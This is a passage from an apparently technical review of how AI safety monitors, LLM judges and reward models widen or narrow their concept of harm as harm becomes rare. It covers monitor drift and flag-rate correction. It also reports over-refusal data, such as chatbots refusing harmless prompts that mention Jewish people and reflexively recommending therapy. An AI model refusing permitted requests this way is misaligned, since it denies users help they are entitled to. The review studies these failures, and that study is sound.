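Wilson's model of the dot task adds together the same two opposing forces, contrast and repetition. Xie and Alanwar's results are evidence against an LLM judge working this way. If the effects simply added up, a change of texts that made a flag more likely after one set of earlier verdicts could not make it less likely after another. But in 8.7% of their tests, the same change of texts moved the probability of a flag in opposite directions depending on the earlier verdicts, by more than 0.2 each way. Computing noise could explain at most about a third of these cases. So even if researchers knew the separate effects of harmless texts and "safe" verdicts, they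 would still have to test the two together.

### After a run of yeses or noes

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested whether earlier questions and answers in a conversation change a model's verdicts. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each area had 21 test items, a third of them meant to be clearly good, a third borderline and a third clearly bad. Each model judged every item ten times alone and ten times after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The answers in the history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

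The answers in these histories were correct, so a history of mostly "no" contained mostly bad items. For forum comments, the design therefore in effect changes the share of inappropriate comments in the history from 90% to 50% to 10% while the test comments stay the same. This is very close to testing whether rarity changes where the judge draws the line for inappropriate comments.

The history changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The share was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, because a model's answers to an uncertain item vary anyway. But when a model judged an item alone, about 97% of its ten answers agreed on average. The standardised effect of the history was 0.36 for the most uncertain items and 0.15 for items that a model had answered the same way every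 time.

Five earlier turns had about as much effect as 50. If that holds more widely, a judge could react to a change in the stream within a few items, and trimming a long conversation to its last few turns would not prevent this. Temkit also tested two models with a history of 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France. The shift was much smaller than after an evenly split history of judgments (0.05 against 0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.18 against 0.45 for Llama 3.2 3B), so most of the effect comes from the earlier judgments rather than the longer prompt.

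The direction is much less clear because the paper is inconsistent about it. Temkit defines a bias score as the change in the probability of a target answer, compared with judging the item alone. The target is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. By this definition, a negative score after a mostly "no" history means "no" became less likely. Yet the abstract and several captions treat negative scores as the model going along with the history. The table shows what each reading implies.

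| History | Average score | Reading by the definition | Reading in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" 11 points likelier | "No" 11 points likelier |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "Yes" 10 points likelier | "No" 10 points likelier |
| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" 5 points likelier | "Yes" 5 points likelier |

An appendix gives raw counts for five forum comments, and they fit the definition. GPT-4.1 Nano called each comment inappropriate ten times out of ten when it judged the comment alone. After a mostly "no" history, it called each one appropriate all ten times, for a score of −1.00.

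The abstract's reading of the scores also doesn't fit the code results, because it would require "no" to become 30 or 45 percentage points more likely. When GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B saw each code item alone, they gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.13 and 0.14, so "no" could gain at most 13 and 14 points on average. In a separate measurement, "yes" became more likely for both models after either kind of lopsided history.

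So a history of judgments made these two models more lenient about code, even when most of the earlier answers were "no". The appendix examples and the results for two models don't show which reading of the average over all twelve is correct. By the definition, "yes" is 6 points less likely after a mostly "yes" history than after a mostly "no" one. This is contrast, and it would lead a moderation judge to flag more comments when most were harmless. By the abstract's reading, "yes" is about 17 points more likely, which is assimilation, and the judge would flag fewer. Temkit has released all 84,088 responses, so anyone could check which reading is correct by counting the answers for forum comments.

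In a further test, three models judged all 21 items of an area in one conversation that included their own earlier answers. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the probability of "no" rose from 0.07 to 1.0. The items were also getting worse, as Temkit acknowledges, so the rise is not evidence that the models drifted toward severity.

### Long lists with more or less harm

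Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied the harmful share directly. They gave three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters long lists of numbered sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They drew the sentences at random from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list, with 128 random lists per setting.

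The models found a larger share of the harmful sentences when harm was more common. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones when harmful sentences rose from 25% to 50% of the total. In signal detection terms, a lower criterion for calling a sentence harmful produces both increases. The models therefore applied the concept of harm more narrowly as harm became rarer, the opposite of what people did with the dots.

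Llama 3 was much less likely to flag a harmless sentence in a long list than when it judged sentences one at a time. When it judged the hate speech collection one sentence at a time, it flagged 71% of sentences, although only 38% were hateful. It caught 89% of the hateful sentences, so it must also have flagged about 60% of the others. In a long list, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share. Even if it flagged 10% of a list in which only 5% of sentences were harmful, it would have flagged at most about 11% of the harmless ones.

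Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a long list gives the model a better idea of how many sentences are harmful, but not of which ones. An accurate judge with a fixed criterion would also flag fewer sentences when fewer were harmful, so a flagged share that follows the true share does not prove this explanation by itself. The changes in the two error rates are better evidence that the criterion moved.

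The models may also have missed some harm because they overlooked sentences in long inputs. This could explain why they found fewer harmful sentences when Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, and why they found harm more reliably near the beginning of a list. The response format could also contribute, because a model that only has to list the numbers of the harmful sentences can skip a sentence without giving a verdict on it, which is impossible in Xie and Alanwar's format. The instructions also told the models to leave out any sentence they were unsure about.

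The experiment used randomly drawn sentences rather than a fixed set of borderline cases, so it shows changes in average error rates but not whether the verdict on a particular sentence changed. The lowest share of harmful sentences it tested, 5%, is still 500 times the December base rate in the opening case.

### Judges that keep to what they learned in training

If a judge has learned a firm boundary in training, the surrounding context may have little influence on most of its verdicts. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested how firm such boundaries were in 13 judges, three of them built for safety work and ten of them general models.

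One test used rewritten versions of the safety policy in the prompt. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy, measured against the original policy.

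When Alloula and colleagues asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", with the same definitions, the judges made more than twice as many of the changes that the new rules required. This suggests that the judges could apply the rules, but that the words "safe" and "unsafe" led them to use the boundary learned in training instead.

In another test, the researchers added a short explanation of a term to each prompt. An explanation that belonged to a different prompt had little effect on accuracy. This is compatible with the finding that neighbouring comments change many verdicts, because an irrelevant definition provides neither another item to compare with nor an earlier verdict. None of these tests changed the surrounding items or the base rate.

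A firm boundary probably protects clear cases better than borderline ones. That would fit Temkit's finding that uncertain items moved most, and Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges were more likely to change a verdict when the prompt contained words that are rare in training data. Added explanations changed about twice as many verdicts on prompts about slang and events from after July 2024 as on the multilingual prompts. If neighbouring items affect verdicts in the same way as added explanations, a judge's boundary would be least stable for new forms of abuse, where a moderation team also has the fewest examples to check it against.

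An operator may find that deliberately changing a judge's policy has little effect on its verdicts, while the other comments that happen to be in the prompt still affect them. The two findings come from different models and data, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But sensitivity to instructions and sensitivity to surrounding comments are clearly separate properties, and testing one does not establish the other.

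### Borderline comments among harmless ones

Xie and Alanwar ran a test close to the missing one in an earlier study of Chinese video comments. They took 144 comments that were borderline for a commercial moderation model and placed them in batches of 16 with either benign or harmful neighbours. They ran the same design on five open models. The neighbours affected the verdicts of every model except GLM-4, whose probabilities moved but rarely reached the threshold for a flag. For four of the models, 10–24% of decisions still differed from those on the same comments judged alone, even after averaging over six batches. They report how many decisions changed but not whether benign neighbours led to more flags or fewer, so the results don't show whether the models' harm concepts widened or narrowed.

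A fuller version could start with 1,000 comments that the judge, when shown each one alone, gives a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.9. The judge would then see each comment in four batches of 25, always in the same position, with 12, 6, 1 or none of its 24 neighbours harmful. The neighbours should be similar in length and topic across the four conditions, so that only their harmfulness changes. A contrast effect would lead the judge to flag more of the 1,000 comments as the number of harmful neighbours fell, while assimilation would lead it to flag fewer.

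The number of comments tested matters because many verdicts will change at random. If 30% of borderline verdicts differ between any two batches, the net change in the share flagged has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points with 1,000 comments, so a five-point shift would be clear. With 144 comments, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, and the same shift could easily be due to chance.

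The researchers could run each batch a second time with the earlier verdicts held fixed to see whether the texts alone can move the boundary. In a running conversation, they could start with half of the items harmful and then lower the share, while keeping it at half in a control conversation, as Levari and colleagues did with dots. They could also add some clearly harmful comments to see whether the judge begins to miss obvious harm as well.

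Different steps in such an experiment would matter to different operators, depending on what their judge reads. If the judge re-checks another monitor's flags, the change in its batches resembles the step from 12 harmful neighbours to none. The step from one to none is closer to the change for a judge that reads the raw stream. A large effect from that smaller step would be more surprising, because most of that judge's batches contained no harm to begin with.

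## Reward models and retraining: how new labels move the boundary

A frozen classifier keeps the boundary it learned in training, and an LLM judge with fixed parameters changes its verdict only when its prompt changes. Retraining can move the boundary permanently because it adjusts the parameters to fit the new labels. Developers retrain reward models especially often because the chatbot they are training keeps producing new kinds of answers.

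### Scores without a zero

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or, in safety work, the safer one. Engineers then fit a model that gives every answer a single number, its reward r, so that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1/(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used it to train a harmless chatbot in an early project at Anthropic. In this model, an answer with a reward of 3 beats one with a reward of 1 about 88% of the time. An answer with a reward of −7 beats one with −9 equally often, because only the difference between the rewards matters.

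Adding the same constant to every reward therefore has no effect on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So comparisons alone do not determine the reward threshold between harmful and harmless answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a safety filter built on a reward model trained only on comparisons needs an extra calibration step.

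The lack of a fixed zero in reward scores matters once developers set a cutoff, but not while they only use the scores to choose between answers to the same prompt. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers combined a helpfulness score with a safety score between 0 and 1, and used the safety score alone whenever it fell below 0.15. On their test set, this cutoff caught 55% of unsafe answers with a precision of 89%. If retraining lowered every raw reward by 0.3 before conversion to the 0-to-1 scale, an answer that used to score 0.18 would score 0.14 and fall below the cutoff, even though the model's prediction for every comparison would be unchanged.

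In practice, rewards carry some absolute information. Meta's team had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the rewards agreed well with the ratings. But the team checked only one set of reward models, and a retrained model would need a new check.

### Three rounds of hedging

Iterated preference training alternates between updating a reward model on raters' choices and training a chatbot on the model's scores. Suppose that about half of a new chatbot's answers to risky prompts are harmful. Most pairs of answers shown to raters then contain a harmful one, and the reward model learns from the raters' choices to give harmful answers low scores. The developer trains the chatbot on these scores, and its harmful answers become rare. In the next round, both answers in a typical pair are harmless, but the rater must still say which is worse, and may choose the one with fewer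 warnings. The developer updates the reward model on these choices and trains the chatbot again.

If raters prefer the more hedged of two harmless answers 70% of the time, the reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between them. The chatbot then learns to hedge. In the next round, raters compare hedged answers with even more hedged ones, and the reward model can learn another gap of 0.85. If the developer pools the comparisons from all rounds, the gaps add up. The table shows how far the original harmless answer falls behind after three rounds.

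| Raters who prefer the more hedged answer | Gap learned per round | Gap after three rounds | Predicted preference for the newest answer over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.54 | 93% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4.16 | 98% |

At 70%, the original answer scores as far below the newest one as a harmful answer would if 93% of raters had rejected it in the first round. The reward model has only learned to rank harmless answers against each other. No one has called the original answer harmful or changed their standard of harm.

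Researchers have measured the early steps of this process. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) put a chatbot through three rounds of preference training, and the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. If the two answers in a comparison pair were independent, the share of pairs with at least one harmful answer would fall from 78% to about 5%. Meta's team also found that as Llama 2 improved, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or "unsure" over successive weekly batches.

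The last step, in which raters keep rewarding extra caution and the gaps add up, is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that a reward model learns little from close comparisons. Llama 2's safety reward model matched annotators' choices on 94.3% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55.3% of near-ties. If raters agree with one another at a similarly low rate on near-ties, the first row of the table is more realistic than the third. Raters may also tire of hedging and start preferring plainer answers.

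When two answers are equally safe, a rater's choice may depend on habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a consistent habit, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers, as if it were part of the reward. In the same way, if raters habitually choose the answer with a disclaimer, a safety score could come to favor disclaimers, even if the raters never considered the other answer unsafe.

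Rescaling can make small gaps in score matter more. Meta's team "whitened" the combined score before training on it, which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that half of the answers in the first round are harmful and score 2.94 below the rest, the gap that corresponds to a 95% preference. The standard deviation is 1.47, so the rescaled gap is 2. In a later round, all answers are harmless, but half of them score 0.85 below the rest because they lack a warning. The standard deviation is now 0.42, so the rescaled gap is again 2. Adding a warning would then raise the chatbot's score as much as avoiding harm did in the first round. This example is idealised, and Meta's team did not report such an effect.

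### Why developers don't simply freeze the reward model

A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score in every round, so its boundary doesn't move. But the chatbot changes and may learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where there were few training examples, so they collected new comparisons every week or so.

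Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation in a simulation. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. With only one round of comparisons, the trained model's gold score eventually fell below zero as it moved far from its starting point, because it exploited errors in the small reward model. With four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at the same distance. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

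The simulation is evidence that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its raters when the raters' standard is fixed. The gold model was frozen, so its standard could not shift toward milder distinctions as answers improved. The simulation also tested general instruction-following rather than harm judgments. The measure Wolf and colleagues propose for comparing two reward models standardises their scores first, which would hide a shift in the whole scale.

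### Adding labels to the pairs

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers and label each one harmful or harmless. They used both kinds of data to train a "cost model", a reward model in which higher scores mean more harm. The labels set the scale's zero point, because each one works like a comparison with an imaginary answer that sits exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. Harmful answers should have a cost above zero, and harmless ones a cost below it.

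Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. In their example, one harmless answer has a cost of −0.9, and raters consistently judge a second harmless answer to be slightly worse. The comparisons push the second answer's cost up, while its "harmless" label pushes it down. If the training data contain N such comparisons and K labels, the two forces balance when

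sigmoid(C) = (N/K) × sigmoid(−0.9 − C),

where C is the second answer's cost. With twice as many comparisons as labels, C is about 0.1, so the model treats an answer labelled harmless as harmful. Pandit and colleagues reach this ratio with only five answers, because five answers form ten pairs.

However, the example counts too many comparisons. Each of the five answers appears in only four of the ten pairs. In the formula that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison comes with a label for both of its answers, so comparisons can't outnumber labels. If the two are equal in number, C is −0.45 and the second answer stays on the harmless side. Comparisons would have to outnumber labels by about 1.7 to 1 for it to cross to the harmful side.

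An answer's harm score falls when it is the safer answer in a pair and rises when it is the more harmful one. When harmful answers are common, a slightly careless but harmless answer is usually the safer one. As harmful answers disappear, it becomes the more harmful one more often, so its score rises. Labels limit this rise as long as the people giving them keep to the same standard.

Pandit and colleagues also compared Dai's cost model with one they had trained on labels alone. Both scored the same 1,000 answers. Dai's model passed 94, of which 86 were safe. The label-trained model passed 786, of which human experts confirmed 714 as safe. Dai's model must therefore have flagged at least 628 of those 714 safe answers.

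A cost model that flags so many harmless answers clearly has a wide concept of harm, but the comparison does not show that learning from pairs caused it. The label-trained model had also learned from examples chosen to include harmless answers with alarming words, and the test prompts came from the same project. Dai's model gave a high harm score to an answer that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. Sensitivity to alarming words explains that error better than training on comparisons does. The experiment also did not follow one model over time, so it cannot show whether the concept had widened.

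### What tests across rounds have measured

Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in each of the three rounds. It classified 95.6% of held-out answers correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The drop is large, but the figures combine false alarms and misses, so the boundary could have moved either way, or it could have stayed the same while the test answers became harder. The chatbot already handled most of the original safety prompts, so from the second round on, researchers also attacked it and added the prompts that worked. This made harm more common in the training data than it would otherwise have been.

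Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds are even less informative about harm, because all 22,000 comparisons collected over about five weeks were about helpfulness. The researchers also left out every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. Those comparisons are the most likely to teach a reward model fine distinctions between harmless answers.

Two more recent experiments tested repeated training, though neither focused on harm. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a reward model over two rounds. The reward model got slightly worse when the new data consisted only of comparisons between the latest chatbot and its predecessor. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. When each cycle restarted from the original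 model, the "lucky" and "misanthropic" personas did not grow stronger from cycle to cycle. This is some evidence against the idea that repetition alone exaggerates whatever a model has learned, but the experiment involved no raters or judgments of harm.

None of these experiments had each round's reward model score the same borderline answers. Such a test could also score a few plainly harmless and plainly harmful answers to each prompt, and check whether the borderline answer's reward had moved closer to those of the harmful ones. Comparing raw rewards would not be enough, because the constant might have changed between rounds.

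### When the labels themselves move

A classifier trained on individual labels learns its harm boundary from the raters. In the earlier example of a judge who weighs range and rank equally, the boundary moved from 0.50 to 0.35 on a severity scale when severe items became rare. A classifier trained on this judge's new labels would learn a boundary of about 0.35. Once frozen, it would keep that boundary even if the judge later returned to the old standard.

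Mixing in older labels helps only partly. If half the labels come from before the shift and half from after it, items between 0.35 and 0.50 are labeled "harmful" about half the time, and a well-fitted classifier gives them a score near 0.5. A team that flags everything that scores above 0.3 would flag them all.

The experiments on dots, faces and research proposals measured a shift in people's judgments, and classifiers learn from the labels they are given. We can infer that professional labels may drift in the same way and shift a deployed classifier retrained on them, but the experiments did not test this.

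*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that people revise their standards while they grade AI outputs. The researchers watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model, mostly one that picked out the names of entities in 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

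Adding a criterion widens the concept of a bad output, because some outputs that used to pass now fail. But in the main example of reinterpreting a criterion, the concept narrowed. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, and later wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. One of the two also gave some bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier ones, which would slow any drift in the recorded labels. The study did not vary how common bad outputs were and had no control group, so it cannot show whether the changes were related to rarity.

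A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), again found that evaluators refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It discusses whether this is real drift or a reaction to the particular outputs, and suggests that people may be revising their standards in light of new information. For a retrained classifier, it matters more whether old and new labels still mean the same thing. If reviewers have discovered a type of abuse that the old rules didn't cover, the new labels are better, and the old ones need correcting so that the classifier doesn't learn from two standards at once.

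People who rate chatbots may also come to expect more. Bai and colleagues found that some older models' scores, based on how often raters preferred them, had changed since an earlier experiment. One of several possible explanations they offered was that their crowdworkers had since become used to better models, but they did not test this.

### Learning only from flagged items

Many teams can't afford to label a random sample of the stream, so they retrain on flagged items that reviewers have checked. In the opening case, the December monitor flags 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, and misses 10 harmful ones, which reviewers never see. The effect on the boundary depends on what the team does with the unreviewed messages.

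- If the team leaves them out, the new labels describe only messages above the old criterion. The classifier has to extrapolate to everything below it.
- If the team assumes that they are harmless, every harmful message below the old criterion enters the training data with the wrong label. The boundary can then easily rise but has no reason to fall, so the likely result is narrowing.
- If the team skips review and treats every flag as harmful, the new classifier learns to copy the old one's boundary, including any widening that has already happened.

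Review is supposed to prevent the last of these outcomes, but when harm is rare, small changes in reviewers' standards can greatly change the training data. Suppose reviewers become slightly stricter and label 5% of the harmless flagged messages as harmful. In January, this adds 495 mild messages to 9,000 truly harmful ones, so mild messages make up about 5% of the examples labelled harmful. In December, the same 5% adds 500 mild messages to only 90 truly harmful ones, so mild messages make up 85% of those examples. The classifier would then learn what "harmful" means mostly from messages that were harmless under the earlier standard.

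These figures assume that reviewers shift by the same amount in both months and catch all the true harm. The low-prevalence effect could lead them to dismiss some of the 90, and prompt feedback could make them more lenient towards the rest. The point about proportions holds in either case, because false alarms greatly outnumber true ones once harm is rare, so the new labels depend mostly on how reviewers judge the false alarms.

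### Why rarer harm can narrow a classifier

If the labels stay correct, retraining on a stream with less harm normally has the opposite effect. The classifier learns that an ambiguous item is now more likely to be harmless and gives it a lower score. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2, a classifier that flags items above a probability of 0.5 catches 84% of harmful items when half of its training items are harmful. After retraining on a representative sample in which 6% are harmful, it would catch 35%. The team may not notice the change, because the cut-off is still 0.5.

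The strength of this effect depends on why an item is ambiguous. A message asking for a bank code may come from a scammer or a relative, and it can be impossible to tell which from the text alone. If scams become rarer, the same text is less likely to be a scam, and the retrained classifier should give it a lower score. An insult is different if the rules define its harm by its wording alone. Raters with a fixed standard would label the same insult the same way however rare insults became, and rarity would not make a classifier narrow its boundary if it could distinguish the wording well enough. For harms defined by wording, little would therefore counteract a change in the raters' standard.

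Teams often avoid the narrowing by giving the classifier equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. But when serious examples run short, a team that wants 5,000 harmful examples for each retraining may begin to accept milder ones, which widens the concept even if no rater has changed their mind. Dai and colleagues used deliberate attacks to find more difficult prompts, which is one way to maintain the supply of real failures without lowering the standard.

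### What over-refusal can and can't show

If reward models widened their concept of harm as chatbots became safer, chatbots should refuse more and more harmless requests. Many do refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. But these refusals are at best indirect evidence about the reward model, because they are the behaviour of the chatbot it helped to train.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

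| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that led to unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Qwen-2.5-7B rarely gave unsafe answers and rarely refused harmless prompts, so a chatbot can become safe without much over-refusal.

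Comparing successive models from one company addresses the question more directly. On another benchmark, ToxiGen, over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. A widening harm concept would produce this pattern, but Meta also changed much else between these models. The Qwen models, by contrast, kept a low refusal rate across generations while their rate of unsafe answers fell slightly. The companies' training choices could explain both trends.

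*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) says that over-refusal usually grows as safety training makes a given model safer. This can be true despite the near-zero correlation across models, because differences between companies' methods may hide the trend.

In experiments, adding safety training to a single model sometimes made it refuse more harmless prompts. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed fairly stable for most models as the amount of DPO safety data grew, but for Llama-3.1-70B it rose above 20% at close to 4,000 examples. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with standard data selection raised the safety score to 100%, but accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82%. The training method proposed in *Addition by Subtraction* slightly increased over-refusal in one model and did not increase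 it in the others.

These experiments added safety data without asking raters to judge increasingly safe versions of a chatbot, so they show that over-refusal can appear without any drift in raters' standards. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests.

One cause of over-refusal is that harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traced how training a model to refuse toxic prompts affected its responses to other prompts. For the model in training, prompts that only seemed toxic were so similar to toxic ones that an update making it refuse one kind also made it refuse the other. This over-refusal appeared early in training, when toxic prompts were common, whereas widening caused by rarity should appear late, after harm has become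 uncommon.

Al Hasan and Biswas found many refusals that seem to be reactions to single words. Llama-3-8B refused a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Meta's team had seen Llama 2 react similarly to words such as "bomb". Adding safety data increased the model's false refusals, which stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but were much more common on 210 prompts written to look dangerous.

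Cautious training data can have the same effect. An early version of Bai and colleagues' chatbot recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To produce the safety data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of each pair. Their choices taught the chatbot what to avoid but not what a good answer to a sensitive question looked like, and a flat refusal could score well. Harm was common in these data, so its rarity can't have been the cause.

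Some over-refusal is a deliberate choice. Pandit and colleagues trained a chatbot with a stronger penalty for harm but kept the same cost model, which judges harm. All the answers they plotted fell on the safe side of the line, but many became much less helpful. The chatbot had become more cautious even though the cost model had not changed, so researchers have to look at a reward model's own scores to find out whether its concept of harm has widened.

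## Measuring widening in a running monitor

Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of harmful messages, and that harm falls from 1% of messages to 0.1% while the monitor's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. At the start, the monitor flags 1.89% of all messages, and nearly half of those flagged are harmful. At the end, it flags 1.59%, a drop of only 16% even though harm has fallen by 90%. Only about one in 18 of the flagged messages is now harmful.

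With a fixed boundary, the monitor would have flagged 1.09% of messages at the end, a fall of 42%, but widening hides most of that fall. If the false-positive rate had reached 1.8%, the flag count would not have fallen.

### Correcting the flag rate

A team that knows its monitor's error rates can try to work back from flags to harm. The standard tool is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. It is the earlier formula for estimating a base rate from a classifier's flags, but in terms of specificity, the share of harmless items that pass:

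base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

As with classifiers, the estimate is unreliable when harm is rare, because nearly all flags are then false alarms. With a flag rate of 1.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99.0% implies that 0.11% of messages are harmful. A specificity of 98.9% implies that none are, and 98.8% gives a negative number. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can therefore change the team's estimate from no harmful messages to more than a thousand per million.

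Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges and show how to calculate its uncertainty. The error rates come from a calibration set, which people and the judge have both labelled. When harm is rare and the stream is large, their formula for the standard error reduces to approximately

√(specificity × (1 − specificity) / m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

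where m is the number of harmless items in the calibration set. With a specificity of 99%, a sensitivity of 90% and 5,000 harmless items, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points, which is more than the entire base rate of 0.1%. Reducing it to a quarter of the base rate would take about 200,000 labelled items. In one of Lee and colleagues' own examples, about 200 labels were enough, but they were estimating a model's accuracy and accepted an interval ten percentage points wide.

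Lee and colleagues also show that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of items changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Widening changes those rates. If the team in the opening example corrects its final flag rate of 1.59% using the original specificity of 99%, it gets a base rate of 0.66% instead of the true 0.1%, because the estimate includes the extra false alarms as harm. The team would then report that harm had fallen by a third.

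Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined a similar shortcut, in which engineers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct the judge's results on another's. The bias depends on the difference between the judge's error rates on the two models' answers, divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Reusing the correction on these questions produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

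Fiedler recommends checking that J is high and stable before trusting a corrected estimate, but these checks are not enough when harms are rare. In the opening example, J is 0.89 at the start and 0.885 at the end, yet the corrected base rate is more than six times too high. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a test score, but here it is five times the true rate of harm.

The formula also fails when a judge misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked transaction agents in production and flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the estimator returns zero or less, no matter how low the judge's sensitivity is.

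A team can avoid relying on old error rates by having people label a fresh random sample each month. PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, starts from the harm rate in such a sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. It handled changing error rates much better in the simulations. But at a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 5,000 messages contains only about five harmful ones. The labelers may also have widened their own concept of harm.

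### Judging old items again

A team that re-judges the same items doesn't need to estimate the harm rate. If the monitor is software and the team has kept the old version, the team can run both versions on both sets of messages. The table gives the flag rates for the opening example.

| | Messages from the start | Messages from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor from the start | 1.89% | 1.09% |
| Monitor from the end | 2.39% | 1.59% |

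The flag rate falls by 0.8 percentage points along each row, where only the messages change, and rises by 0.5 points down each column, where only the monitor changes.

This works well for a classifier that scores messages one at a time. But surrounding items may affect the verdicts of people, and of LLM judges that see many items together. A reviewer who gets a block of old messages sees harm often again and may return to the old boundary. The team should therefore mix unmarked old messages into the current queue, a few at a time. It also needs to have recorded the original verdicts, because a reviewer can't return to their state of mind from last January.

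The hidden items should be too few to change the mix of messages the reviewer sees. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists did not notice that mammograms had been planted, even though the planting roughly tripled the share of cancers. Adding 50 borderline messages to every thousand would be far more disruptive, because the reviewer would see a steady supply of doubtful cases. People may also remember striking messages and repeat their earlier answers. A team can reduce this by dividing the hidden items into several sets of similar severity and using each set only occasionally.

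The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose a monitor judges 400 borderline items again after six months and changes 90 verdicts, 60 from pass to flag and 30 from flag to pass. If both directions were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 9.5. The observed difference of 30 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though it could easily produce a split of 50 and 40.

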